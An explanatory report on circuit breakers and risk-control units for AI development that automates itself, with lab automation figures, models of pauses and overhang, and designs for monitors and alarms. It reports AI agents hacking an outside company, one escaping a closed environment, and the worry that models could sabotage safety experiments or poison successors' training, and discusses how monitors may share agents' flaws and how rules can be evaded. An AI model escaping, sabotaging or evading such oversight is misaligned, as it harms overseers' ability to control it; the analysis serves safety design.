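# Risk-control units and circuit breakers for AI development: how they would slow or cut the loop in which AI builds AI, and what they cost

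## How AI development feeds on itself, and where it could be interrupted

Companies that build artificial intelligence now use their own AI models for part of the work of building the next ones. A better model writes better code and runs more experiments, which helps its makers produce a still better model. This cycle is the development loop, often called recursive self-improvement, especially when people imagine it running with no human involvement. Because each gain can speed up the next, the loop might move too fast for people to check, and there are now many proposals for interrupting it. Some would set up a circuit breaker, a rule or mechanism fixed in advance that halts an activity when a stated condition holds. Others would create a risk-control unit, a department with its own staff, tools and reporting line that can limit or stop the work of the people who build AI. Both slow development.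 Almost nobody has tested either under controlled conditions inside an AI laboratory, so the case for them rests on mathematical models, analogies with other industries and a handful of events from 2026.

### One turn of the loop

An agent usually does the work inside the loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), roughly defines an agent as a language model that observes the state of a task, acts on it through software tools, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. For example, an engineer who wants to train a model faster states that goal, and the agent writes the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic gives each of its new Claude models a small version of this job, in which it must speed up a small model's training code without failing the correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June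 2026), Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has, so they do not carry over to real training.

Next, a person or an AI has to judge the result. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they are merged, and people review code too. Research findings are harder to judge. In one experiment, Anthropic gave AI agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents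 closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Whatever passes this judgement can go into a training run, the long computation on a great many chips that sets a model's internal numbers. The run starts with pretraining on an enormous amount of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring signal strengthens the behaviour that scored well. AI models can generate both the practice material and the scores for this stage too.

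The final step is internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model, often before release. Some of that use is for AI research, which completes the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

### How far the loop has closed

Most figures on AI's role in building AI come from the companies themselves, and they measure different things. Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This counts only lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company thinks the count is conservative, partly because its attribution has gaps, and its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts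 and experimental code. Lines of code are a poor proxy for progress. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no person involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration) or higher, and none was at AL5.

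To arrive at the 26%, Anthropic staff drew about 15,000 tasks from the work records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 types. Claude then investigated how people carried out each type, and a separate Claude assigned the level. These details come from *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic therefore chose the sample and used its own model to grade it. A share of tasks also differs from a share of progress, because the tasks that humans still do (deciding which problems matter, which results to trust) may be the ones that determine how fast research moves.

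OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That date is a target and doesn't show how much of OpenAI's research AI does today.

None of this shows how much sooner the next model will arrive. Anthropic's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Under the July version, the company reaches the threshold if overall capability is advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI's automation of research, rather than extra compute, plausibly explains the speed-up (summarised in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its August risk report, Anthropic did not believe that its models had reached this threshold (Rodriguez,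 *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

By November that finding looked doubtful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved on a benchmark index since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was "about twice", with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and it attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, though that figure was also very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own model documentation had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September (according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) and of 1.7 times in a later release.

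Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The answer depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. If AI accounts for four-fifths of the gain in pace from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone explains a pace of about 1.7, which is less than a doubling *due to AI*. But the policy, as Cotra reads it, requires only a doubled pace that AI plausibly explains.

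Outsiders can check this only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also concedes that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR did not find a closed loop. AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

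### Where it can be interrupted

A control can slow, limit or cut such a loop, and words like "pause" and "delay" tend to blur these differences. Slowing makes each cycle longer but lets all the work through. Limiting lets less through in each cycle, for instance fewer AI-made changes or less compute for AI-run experiments. Cutting lets nothing through while it lasts. A cut at one point may not stop the whole loop, because work can continue by another route. For example, a laboratory that locks away its newest model still has the previous one, which was the newest a few months ago.

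The most direct place to intervene is the use of the newest model for research. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on making future models more capable. He recommended 60 to 90 days as a general rule, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Such a wait slows the loop in the strict sense, because it lengthens the feedback delay, the time between a gain in capability and its return as faster research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. If it takes six more generations of Claude to get from the take-off of self-improvement to dangerous levels of capability, as he supposes, the waits add up to 84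 days. Two weeks is arguably a noticeable part of the current cycle, since METR saw three unreleased models finish training between July and October, but the true delay is shorter than two weeks because the older models keep working during the wait.

The loop could also be interrupted at compute, since experiments need chips and a laboratory could ration the chips its agents may use. If AI ever does all the research, Anthropic expects the pace to depend on compute and on how fast the AI finds ways to use it more efficiently, which would make rationing a powerful limit. Rationing looks less effective against the present acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, so a rule that merely held compute to its old growth path would not have prevented it.

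The loop can also be interrupted when AI-made changes come up for acceptance, because a reviewer can reject them. Anthropic runs every agent action past an automated monitor before it takes effect, and in August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. This catches individual dangerous actions but leaves the volume of work almost unchanged. Human review restricts the loop more. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, so it limits the loop without having been designed to. Commercial pressure favors easing that bottleneck with automated reviewers. In a retrospective test, Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

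The start of a training run is easier to control than a stream of small changes because it is a single, expensive event that somebody has to order. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked an outside company. Delaying a training run does not affect models that already exist.

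For those, the remaining place to interrupt the loop is internal deployment, and Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. The 14-day rule bars a single use and exempts safety work, whereas delaying deployment can also keep the model from people who would use it to find security holes or study its behaviour.

### What a circuit breaker consists of

Any circuit breaker needs a measurement, a trigger (the measured condition that sets it off), something that stops the work, and someone who may restart it. Preferably, it also has a restart condition that says what that person must show first. Anthropic similarly says a credible pause between companies must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". "Circuit breakers" is also the name of an unrelated machine-learning technique that changes a model's internal representations to keep it from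 producing harmful output.

The arrangements of 2026 do not fully provide these four parts. Anthropic's acceleration threshold has a measurement and a trigger. But by Rodriguez's account, the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own development in place by then, so reaching the threshold does not in itself stop any work. The measurement is also too imprecise for the trigger. The threshold of 2 is near the middle of METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so a breaker relying on that estimate could easily halt work when nothing dangerous was happening (a false trip) or let work continue when there was danger (a missed trip).

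The 14-day rule has a much clearer trigger, the end of a training run, but it lifts after a fixed time, and nobody has to show that the model is safe. Anthropic says it will extend the delay to pretraining if its safety and security work has not progressed enough by January, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day the run begins, and that the company itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research. That objection seems right, and it is the main argument for giving the power to stop to someone other than the people who want to continue.

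### Whether the loop needs interrupting

The case for interrupting the loop starts with the risk that models pass their flaws on to their successors. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their makers did not intend, and Anthropic worries that such faults could compound as models build other models, becoming more frequent and less understood. astrangeattractor's *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI systems could also do harm on purpose, by sabotaging safety experiments or poisoning the training of later models. Unlike an ordinary software bug, which stays where it is until someone finds it, a flaw in one model may affect both the next model and the tools people use to look for flaws.

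The other strand concerns time. According to Rodriguez, every turn of the loop brings the next model sooner and leaves less time to verify it before it helps build another. If people cannot review code as fast as AI produces it, they can let it queue, accept it unreviewed, or have another model review it. Letting it queue slows the loop, but the other two options stop human review from limiting the loop's speed just as output grows.

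Some, however, doubt that the loop is strong enough to matter. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some participants at an expert workshop in July 2025 saw AI-assisted research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* granted that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but said the gain was probably too small to cause a large acceleration. Researchers' own reports of their productivity also deserve suspicion. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview quadrupled their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that the equivalent speed-up in labour was about 1.55 times. By October, informal polls had reached twelvefold, but METR treated them as very weak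 evidence.

METR's November findings weaken the doubt, because they make it hard to maintain that AI has no visible effect on the pace of development at Anthropic. But the effect could still level off, since a one-time doubling and a process that keeps doubling look much the same after a single year. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that it has no confidence in that conclusion. Whether the effect levels off or keeps doubling depends on how the strength of the feedback compares with the rate at which further progress gets harder. This ratio is called the reproduction number.

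## What mathematical models say about delays, limits and halts

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to AI development. An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other. In Burtsev's model, AI progress amplifies itself when each small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle. The preprint has no measurements from inside a laboratory, so it can't show how close the real loop is to that point. But the model separates the effects of slowing, limiting and cutting the loop, which differ a lot.

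### The parts of the loop

Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Without feedback, capability would grow at a baseline rate that depends on compute, money and human effort. Growth slows as the easier discoveries run out, which Burtsev calls the hardening of the frontier. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is the proportional drop in research productivity for each unit of capability gained.

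Feedback works against hardening. The recursive gain, *a*, is how much one more unit of capability would raise later research productivity if all of AI's work reached the next system. Usually only some of it does, and the operational closure, χ (chi), is the fraction of the gain that survives review, testing and training to get there. Closure is distinct from autonomy, because a laboratory full of people can have high closure if they evaluate and adopt AI's work efficiently, and a fully automated one can have low closure if its results keep failing their tests. The last quantity is the feedback delay, τ (tau).

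The reproduction number is then

R = (closure × recursive gain) / hardening = χa / σ

To see why 1 is the dividing line, suppose a laboratory stumbles on a trick that puts its AI slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Hardening erodes this lead, because being ahead means already working on harder problems. Feedback adds to it, because the better AI makes later research faster. If R is above 1, feedback adds more than hardening takes away, and the lead grows from cycle to cycle. If R is below 1, the lead fades. The speed at which this happens follows from

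λ + vσ = vσR · exp(−λτ)

Here λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which the small lead grows, or shrinks if λ is negative. Capability is currently advancing at speed v, so hardening alone would erode the lead at rate vσ. The factor exp(−λτ) appears because today's feedback comes from the lead as it was one delay ago, when a growing lead was smaller.

If λ is zero, the equation reduces to R = 1, whatever the values of v and τ. The speed of research and the length of the delay therefore affect how fast small gains grow or fade, but not whether they grow. A laboratory with a lot of chips and staff can progress quickly even with R below 1. R can also pass 1 without anyone noticing, because the growth is very slow at first.

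Burtsev also runs the full model forward in time, which requires assuming values for nearly all its inputs. Capability is measured from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of the current research paradigm). Artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level competence across many tasks) is set at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Burtsev picks a baseline rate that puts AGI 24 years away without feedback, in line with a recent expert survey. The delay is half a year, closure starts at one half and rises with capability, and only the recursive gain differs between scenarios. The years in the table below are Burtsev's, and the peak values of R follow from his formula.

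| Scenario | Recursive gain | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev says that no direct evidence constrains the recursive gain, the rise in closure or the hardening, and that he chose their values to produce different kinds of behaviour. The dates are therefore illustrations, not forecasts, and are unsuitable for estimating how many years of delay a control would provide.

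The pattern is still useful for circuit-breaker design. In the smooth-scaling scenario, R never comes near 1, yet feedback brings ASI forward by about 22 years, so holding R below 1 would not stop AI from speeding up its own development. In the weak scenario, R rises just above 1 and falls back well before AGI because hardening catches up. A breaker set to trip at R = 1 would halt work during an episode that was going to end anyway, although the head start gained in that episode would have lasted. In the rapid scenario, ASI follows AGI by only 0.45 years, less than a single feedback delay, so a breaker that trips only after comparing several development cycles would act far too late.

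### Slowing the loop compared with limiting it

Burtsev's growth equation can easily be applied to circuit breakers, though he does not do this himself. The values here are invented for illustration and are not his. Suppose that vσ is 2 a year, R is 1.5 and the feedback delay is half a year. A small lead then grows at about 0.43 a year and doubles in 1.6 years. The table shows how various controls would affect that growth.

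| Control | R | Growth rate per year | What happens to a small lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.43 | doubles in 1.6 years |
| 14 days added to the delay | 1.5 | 0.41 | doubles in 1.7 years |
| 90 days added to the delay | 1.5 | 0.34 | doubles in 2.1 years |
| Delay doubled to one year | 1.5 | 0.28 | doubles in 2.5 years |
| Compute and staff cut until research runs at half speed | 1.5 | 0.29 | doubles in 2.4 years |
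| Closure cut by 40% | 0.9 | −0.10 | halves in 6.7 years |

Making the loop wait longer or giving it fewer resources slows the growth of small gains but can't reverse it, however long the delay or tight the limit. Cutting closure by 40% can reverse it, because that lowers R from 1.5 to 0.9, which is below 1.

The first two waits correspond to Anthropic's rule and the upper end of what Amodei recommended. The 14 days hardly matter in this example, but the effect of a wait depends on how fast research is moving. At the start of Burtsev's scenarios, vσ is only about 0.08 a year, and doubling the delay would lower the growth rate from 3.9% to 3.7%, again with R at 1.5. As research becomes very fast, the growth rate approaches a ceiling equal to the natural logarithm of R, divided by the delay, and extra compute cannot push it higher. For R = 1.5, the ceiling is about 0.81 a year with a half-year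 delay and 0.41 with a full year. A compulsory wait is therefore a weak control while people still do much of the research, but it would become much stronger if AI ever did nearly all of it.

A 40% cut in closure would require reviewers to reject two-fifths of the improvements that would otherwise have reached the next model, counted by value rather than by number. Anthropic's automated monitor falls far short of that and was never meant to reach it. Bringing R down to 1 would take a cut of one-third if R starts at 1.5, two-thirds if it starts at 3, and about four-fifths at the peak of Burtsev's rapid scenario. Nobody has measured R, so nobody knows how strict a review would have to be, and a limit that is slightly too lax would only slow the loop.

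Rationing compute may do more than the table suggests. Burtsev points out that compute can raise closure or the recursive gain, or shorten the development cycle, which his minimal model leaves out. Even if rationing only slowed progress, it could matter. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a model of AI progress with OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which the growth of compute slows. In that illustrative case, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

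A long enforced delay can raise or lower the risk, depending on what people learn during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of irreversibly losing control over AI. Both numbers are judgments by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, not estimates from data. One rule the paper examines makes researchers use the model from 21 months earlier, which delays milestones by up to a year. Most of that extra time comes near the end, when the models in use are already dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing in the meantime, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, the rule's effect ranges from a 12-point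 rise to a 36-point fall.

### What remains of a temporary halt

A halt is the most drastic control while it lasts, but it has little lasting effect. In Burtsev's model, R depends on capability, which is the same the day after a halt as the day before. If the same people restart the same process with the same tools, they follow the same path, only later. In the rapid scenario, a six-month halt before AGI, with everything frozen, delays the two thresholds from 4.50 and 4.95 years to 5.00 and 5.45, so they remain 0.45 years apart.

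The same six-month halt would help more between the two thresholds, because it would lengthen the most dangerous interval from 0.45 years to 0.95, when people would most need the time. Even then, researchers may recover some of the lost time. If improvements already in testing reach them during the halt, they restart with better tools than they had before. Burtsev's equation implies that the time recovered this way can't exceed one feedback delay, but a halt of a few weeks could still lose much of its effect.

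A larger version of this worry is usually called overhang. While an AI laboratory is halted, factories keep making chips, new data centres open and people think of new ideas. When work resumes, AI might reach the level it would have reached anyway in one jump. The halt would then have gained little time and made the eventual change more abrupt.

*Cruxes for overhang* describes two possibilities. Either progress resumes at its old rate, so a halt delays it by the halt's full length, or progress follows an underlying curve that the laboratory catches up with after the halt. The post concludes that the truth is somewhere between the two but does not determine where. Burtsev's equation gives the first result if the baseline rate is constant, and a result closer to the second if that rate keeps rising while the laboratory is idle.

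In Gan's model, a pause delays the final milestone by less than its own length, and an early pause delays it less than a late one. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, and that research capacity doubles every year, because four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. By Gan's formula, a 12-month pause at the very start delays the final milestone by only about 5.2 months, since the laboratory resumes with twice the research capacity. A pause of the same length that begins in month 12 delays it by about 9.3 months.

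In Gan's model, the early pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it, because the laboratory waits with a fairly harmless model and later spends less time with each dangerous one. If nobody learns anything, a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The early-pause result assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how far capability moves, not how quickly. People who worry about a sudden jump reject that assumption, and Gan acknowledges that without it, fast catch-up could add risk.

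*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a sharp jump after a pause would be much less surprising if the pause held back a single input while everything else carried on, but that real development has many bottlenecks at once. This seems right for a broad halt. In the compute-slowdown forecast, for instance, experiments produce better algorithms, so stopping the experiments also stops most new ideas. The argument doesn't hold for a narrow halt. If a laboratory postpones a training run but lets its researchers continue to experiment, it holds back only one input, and their new ideas will be available when the run begins. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is of this kind unless the company also slows its experiments.

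*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for technologies that stopped and then caught up, and finds them uncommon, which is slightly reassuring. Land speed records partly fit, though the jump did not last, and something similar may have happened to the US navy between the world wars. But land speed cars don't help design faster cars, so these cases are weak evidence about a technology with a strong feedback loop.

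The best answer to the objection is a halt that changes how research resumes. Gan models one such halt, called learn-then-replay. The laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research for a year. It then resumes capability research, but with only as much compute as it would have used a year earlier, which is now an eighth of its total instead of half. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late, without a jump, and the laboratory can keep using the remaining compute for safety research. In Gan's scenario the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario otherwise assumes. These results depend on all the guesswork behind the 75%. The mechanism depends on much less guesswork, and it implies that a restart condition should specify how fast the work may go as well as whether it may resume.

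Keeping to such a limit would take discipline, because the unused compute would be a constant temptation to exceed it. Gan (2026) estimates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a trailing country would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if it broke an agreed pause at the start, but only 5.74 months if it did so after two years, because both sides' chips accumulate during the pause.

### Two laboratories

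Laboratories learn from each other's publications, reuse each other's software and hire each other's staff. Burtsev's extended model therefore replaces the single loop considered so far with a network, in which each laboratory has a term for its own loop and a transfer term for what it gains from each of the others. The network's reproduction number is the factor by which gains multiply per cycle once they have spread between the laboratories (the largest eigenvalue of the table of terms).

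In an example whose values are also invented, two identical laboratories have own-loop terms of 0.8 and transfer terms of 0.4 in each direction. Neither would amplify its gains alone, because 0.8 is below 1. When they are linked, a gain of 1 at both becomes 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 at each in the next cycle, so the pair amplifies its gains.

If one of the laboratories installs a control that halves its own loop, from 0.8 to 0.4, the network value falls only to about 1.05, and small gains still grow. If the laboratory removes its own loop, the value falls to about 0.97, barely below the threshold of 1, because its researchers still take up and pass on ideas. A single laboratory's risk-control unit could therefore work perfectly and hardly change the outcome.

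The same total reduction works better when the laboratories split it. If both cut their own loops by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, the network value is exactly 1.0, which is lower than if one laboratory halves its loop and the other changes nothing. Halving the transfer in both directions also gives 1.0, with neither laboratory's own loop changed. In Burtsev's simulations, the network of laboratories that share the most goes from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for closed laboratories, even though it puts in 20% less research effort. Openness weakens a control that only one laboratory applies, but it also has benefits that this model doesn't include, such as letting outsiders check safety claims.

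Rules about what an individual AI system may do have a similar problem. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes a moratorium on AI that improves itself or trains other AI without a person in the loop, but concedes that it would be easy to get around by joining two systems that are each permitted. Laboratories could do this without any bad intent. If two companies each stop using their own newest model for research but buy access to the other's, they obey the rule, and the gains pass through the transfer terms instead. A rule about the newest models would have to cover purchased ones too.

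The size of the real transfer terms is unknown. In Gan's model of a leading and a trailing country, the trailing country initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, but that figure follows from assumptions about lags and catch-up times, and nobody has measured it.

### Whether the loop is strong enough to need a breaker

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come closest to putting a real number on the loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is the product of three quantities:

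(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. It already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the condition, like Burtsev's, is a ratio of feedback to that growing difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

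They have almost no evidence for the middle quantity. For the product to exceed 1, this quantity must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point would have to make research about 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. The product is then a little under 0.6, so the loop was not self-sustaining over that period.

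With Redwood Research's lower estimate of 1.55-fold, the return is only about 3% per point and the loop is further from the threshold.

However, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the future depends on the return on the next point. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would be the same, but the latest return would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has in fact been rising. The calculation also leaves out a slower loop through the economy, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data. A breaker that stops research but not sales would leave that loop running.

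Two of the authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The paper predates METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, but that finding doesn't mean the product is above 1, because a loop below the threshold also speeds up progress while capability is rising. Burtsev similarly argues that the slope of a benchmark isn't enough to tell a self-amplifying loop from a fast one.

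Cunningham and colleagues also describe ways an acceleration could end by itself. AI may speed up only some parts of model development. If two steps of training use equal amounts of compute and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and stays there until somebody improves the other step. Some improvements also have a low limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They expect such growth spurts. A breaker might well trip during one, and it would be hard to tell at the time whether the acceleration was about to end by itself.

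They differ from Burtsev's minimal model in how they treat compute, which matters for rationing. If AI researchers need a lot of experimental compute to be useful, a shortage reduces how much a more capable model adds to research. Rationing would then weaken the loop as well as slow it, and could take it below the threshold. The evidence on how far AI labour can replace experimental compute is inconclusive, so it's unclear whether a compute cap would only slow the loop or also limit it.

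Nathan Lambert thinks that even without a circuit breaker, friction will cause most of the slowdown that one would. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects the resulting progress to be closer to linear than exponential. One reason is that AI is good at improving a single measurable target, while the best researchers make many ideas work together across many targets. He says that over 90% of the challenge in the last stage of training is getting the final 1–3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere.

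Lambert also doubts the value of ever more agents. A researcher can usefully direct three or four of them, some people can handle 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks every day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He cites Amdahl's law from computer design, which implies that if a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, even unlimited workers can make it at most ten times faster. He also expects people to keep arguing over who gets the chips, because the largest experiments are so expensive.

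In Burtsev's terms, the first of these means a low recursive gain, and the others mean low closure or a limit on the speed of research. If Lambert is right, R probably stays below 1 and a circuit breaker would rarely have anything to stop, so most of its halts would be false trips. His argument about the narrowness of AI research is persuasive for now. His argument about directing agents is weaker, because it applies best while a person hands out the tasks, and AI can increasingly do that too (Lambert replies that the models will soon hit the same limit). More importantly, friction is not a safety device, because nobody chose where it sets in and laboratories are working to remove it, for example by replacing overstretched human reviewers with automated ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that frictions typically bend runaway growth in finite systems into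 an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows at what point this will happen in AI research.

On the available numbers, the loop was probably below the threshold in mid-2026 and getting stronger. This favours building a breaker before anyone can show that it is needed, because in Burtsev's model R can pass 1 well before the acceleration is visible. R is not yet a practical trigger, because a laboratory would have to know how much each new model adds to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring this with randomised trials. They also ask laboratories to publish how their research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI. Until such data exist, a breaker has to rely on directly observable conditions, such as the end of a training run, the amount of compute in use or what an agent is about to do.

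## Designs for separate software that can stop the work

Software that ends a training run at a preset point can be very simple, but software that detects when an agent is doing something it shouldn't is much more complicated and is now often AI itself. A 2016 online discussion about whether companies would let AI make decisions that could ruin them centered on much the same difference.

### The argument for separation

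One participant thought companies already did so and pointed to algorithmic trading, where Knight Capital had lost $440 million in under an hour because of a software fault. Another replied that people watch trading systems carefully and that separate risk software limits what these systems can do. The objection was that risk software is still software, so adding it makes little difference. The defender answered that complexity is what matters. A filter that rejects any order above a certain size is one line long, and anyone can read it and see what it will do.

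The critic then pointed out that a trading system could split a large order into two smaller ones that both pass the filter. The defender expected staff to notice this and correct the system. But if they do so by making the filter more complicated, it gradually becomes as hard to understand as the system it guards.

The defender probably had the better case for trading. The sophisticated part of a trading system usually only predicts prices, and does not account for money or limits on what the firm may hold. Ordinary code turns the predictions into orders, so the sophisticated part can affect the market only through the numbers it passes to that code. An AI research agent is not confined to a single channel like this, because it writes programs, runs them, installs other people's software and sometimes uses a network.

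Some conditions in AI development are as easy to state as an order size, such as how many chips are in use or whether a training run has ended. The problems people fear are usually harder to test for. No single line of code can detect that an agent has gone beyond its task or that a code change will give the next model a hidden flaw. The critic was right about such cases, because the software has to interpret what the agents are doing. Developers increasingly use AI models for this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models".

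A complicated detector can be connected to a very simple off switch, and both can be kept out of reach of the agents they control. This separation helps more when the parts fail for different reasons. After one of its agents got out of a closed environment in September 2026, OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent levels, either of which should be enough alone, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. If each level fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000, but the second level adds no protection if the same mistake disables both. A monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches is worrying because it may share their mistakes.

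### The main designs

The designs differ mostly in how much judgement the measurement takes.

| Design | Measurement | Trigger | What stops | Restart | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm with a deadline for staff | what agents think and do | a severe alert that staff can't dismiss within 30 minutes | the activity behind the alert | approval by authorised staff | in use at OpenAI |
| Automatic shutdown | what agents think and do | a severe alert, or no answer to one | the run behind the alert | approval by authorised staff | partly built at OpenAI |
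| Cap on compute or agents | chips or agents in use | reaching the cap | work above the cap | free capacity, or a higher cap | an idea, with no published rule |
| Bar on the newest model | ranking of models | a laboratory takes first place | its use of that model for frontier research | another laboratory overtakes it | a suggestion |
| Licensed chips | a valid licence on the chip | the licence lapses | the chip | a new licence | a proposal from 2024 |

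### Alarms with a deadline

OpenAI introduced its alarm rule in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. AI monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of their finding something worrying. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, day or night. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Up to an hour can pass between the finding and the pause, even if both time limits are met.

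The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. It also covers any use of tools by Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI thought might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models.
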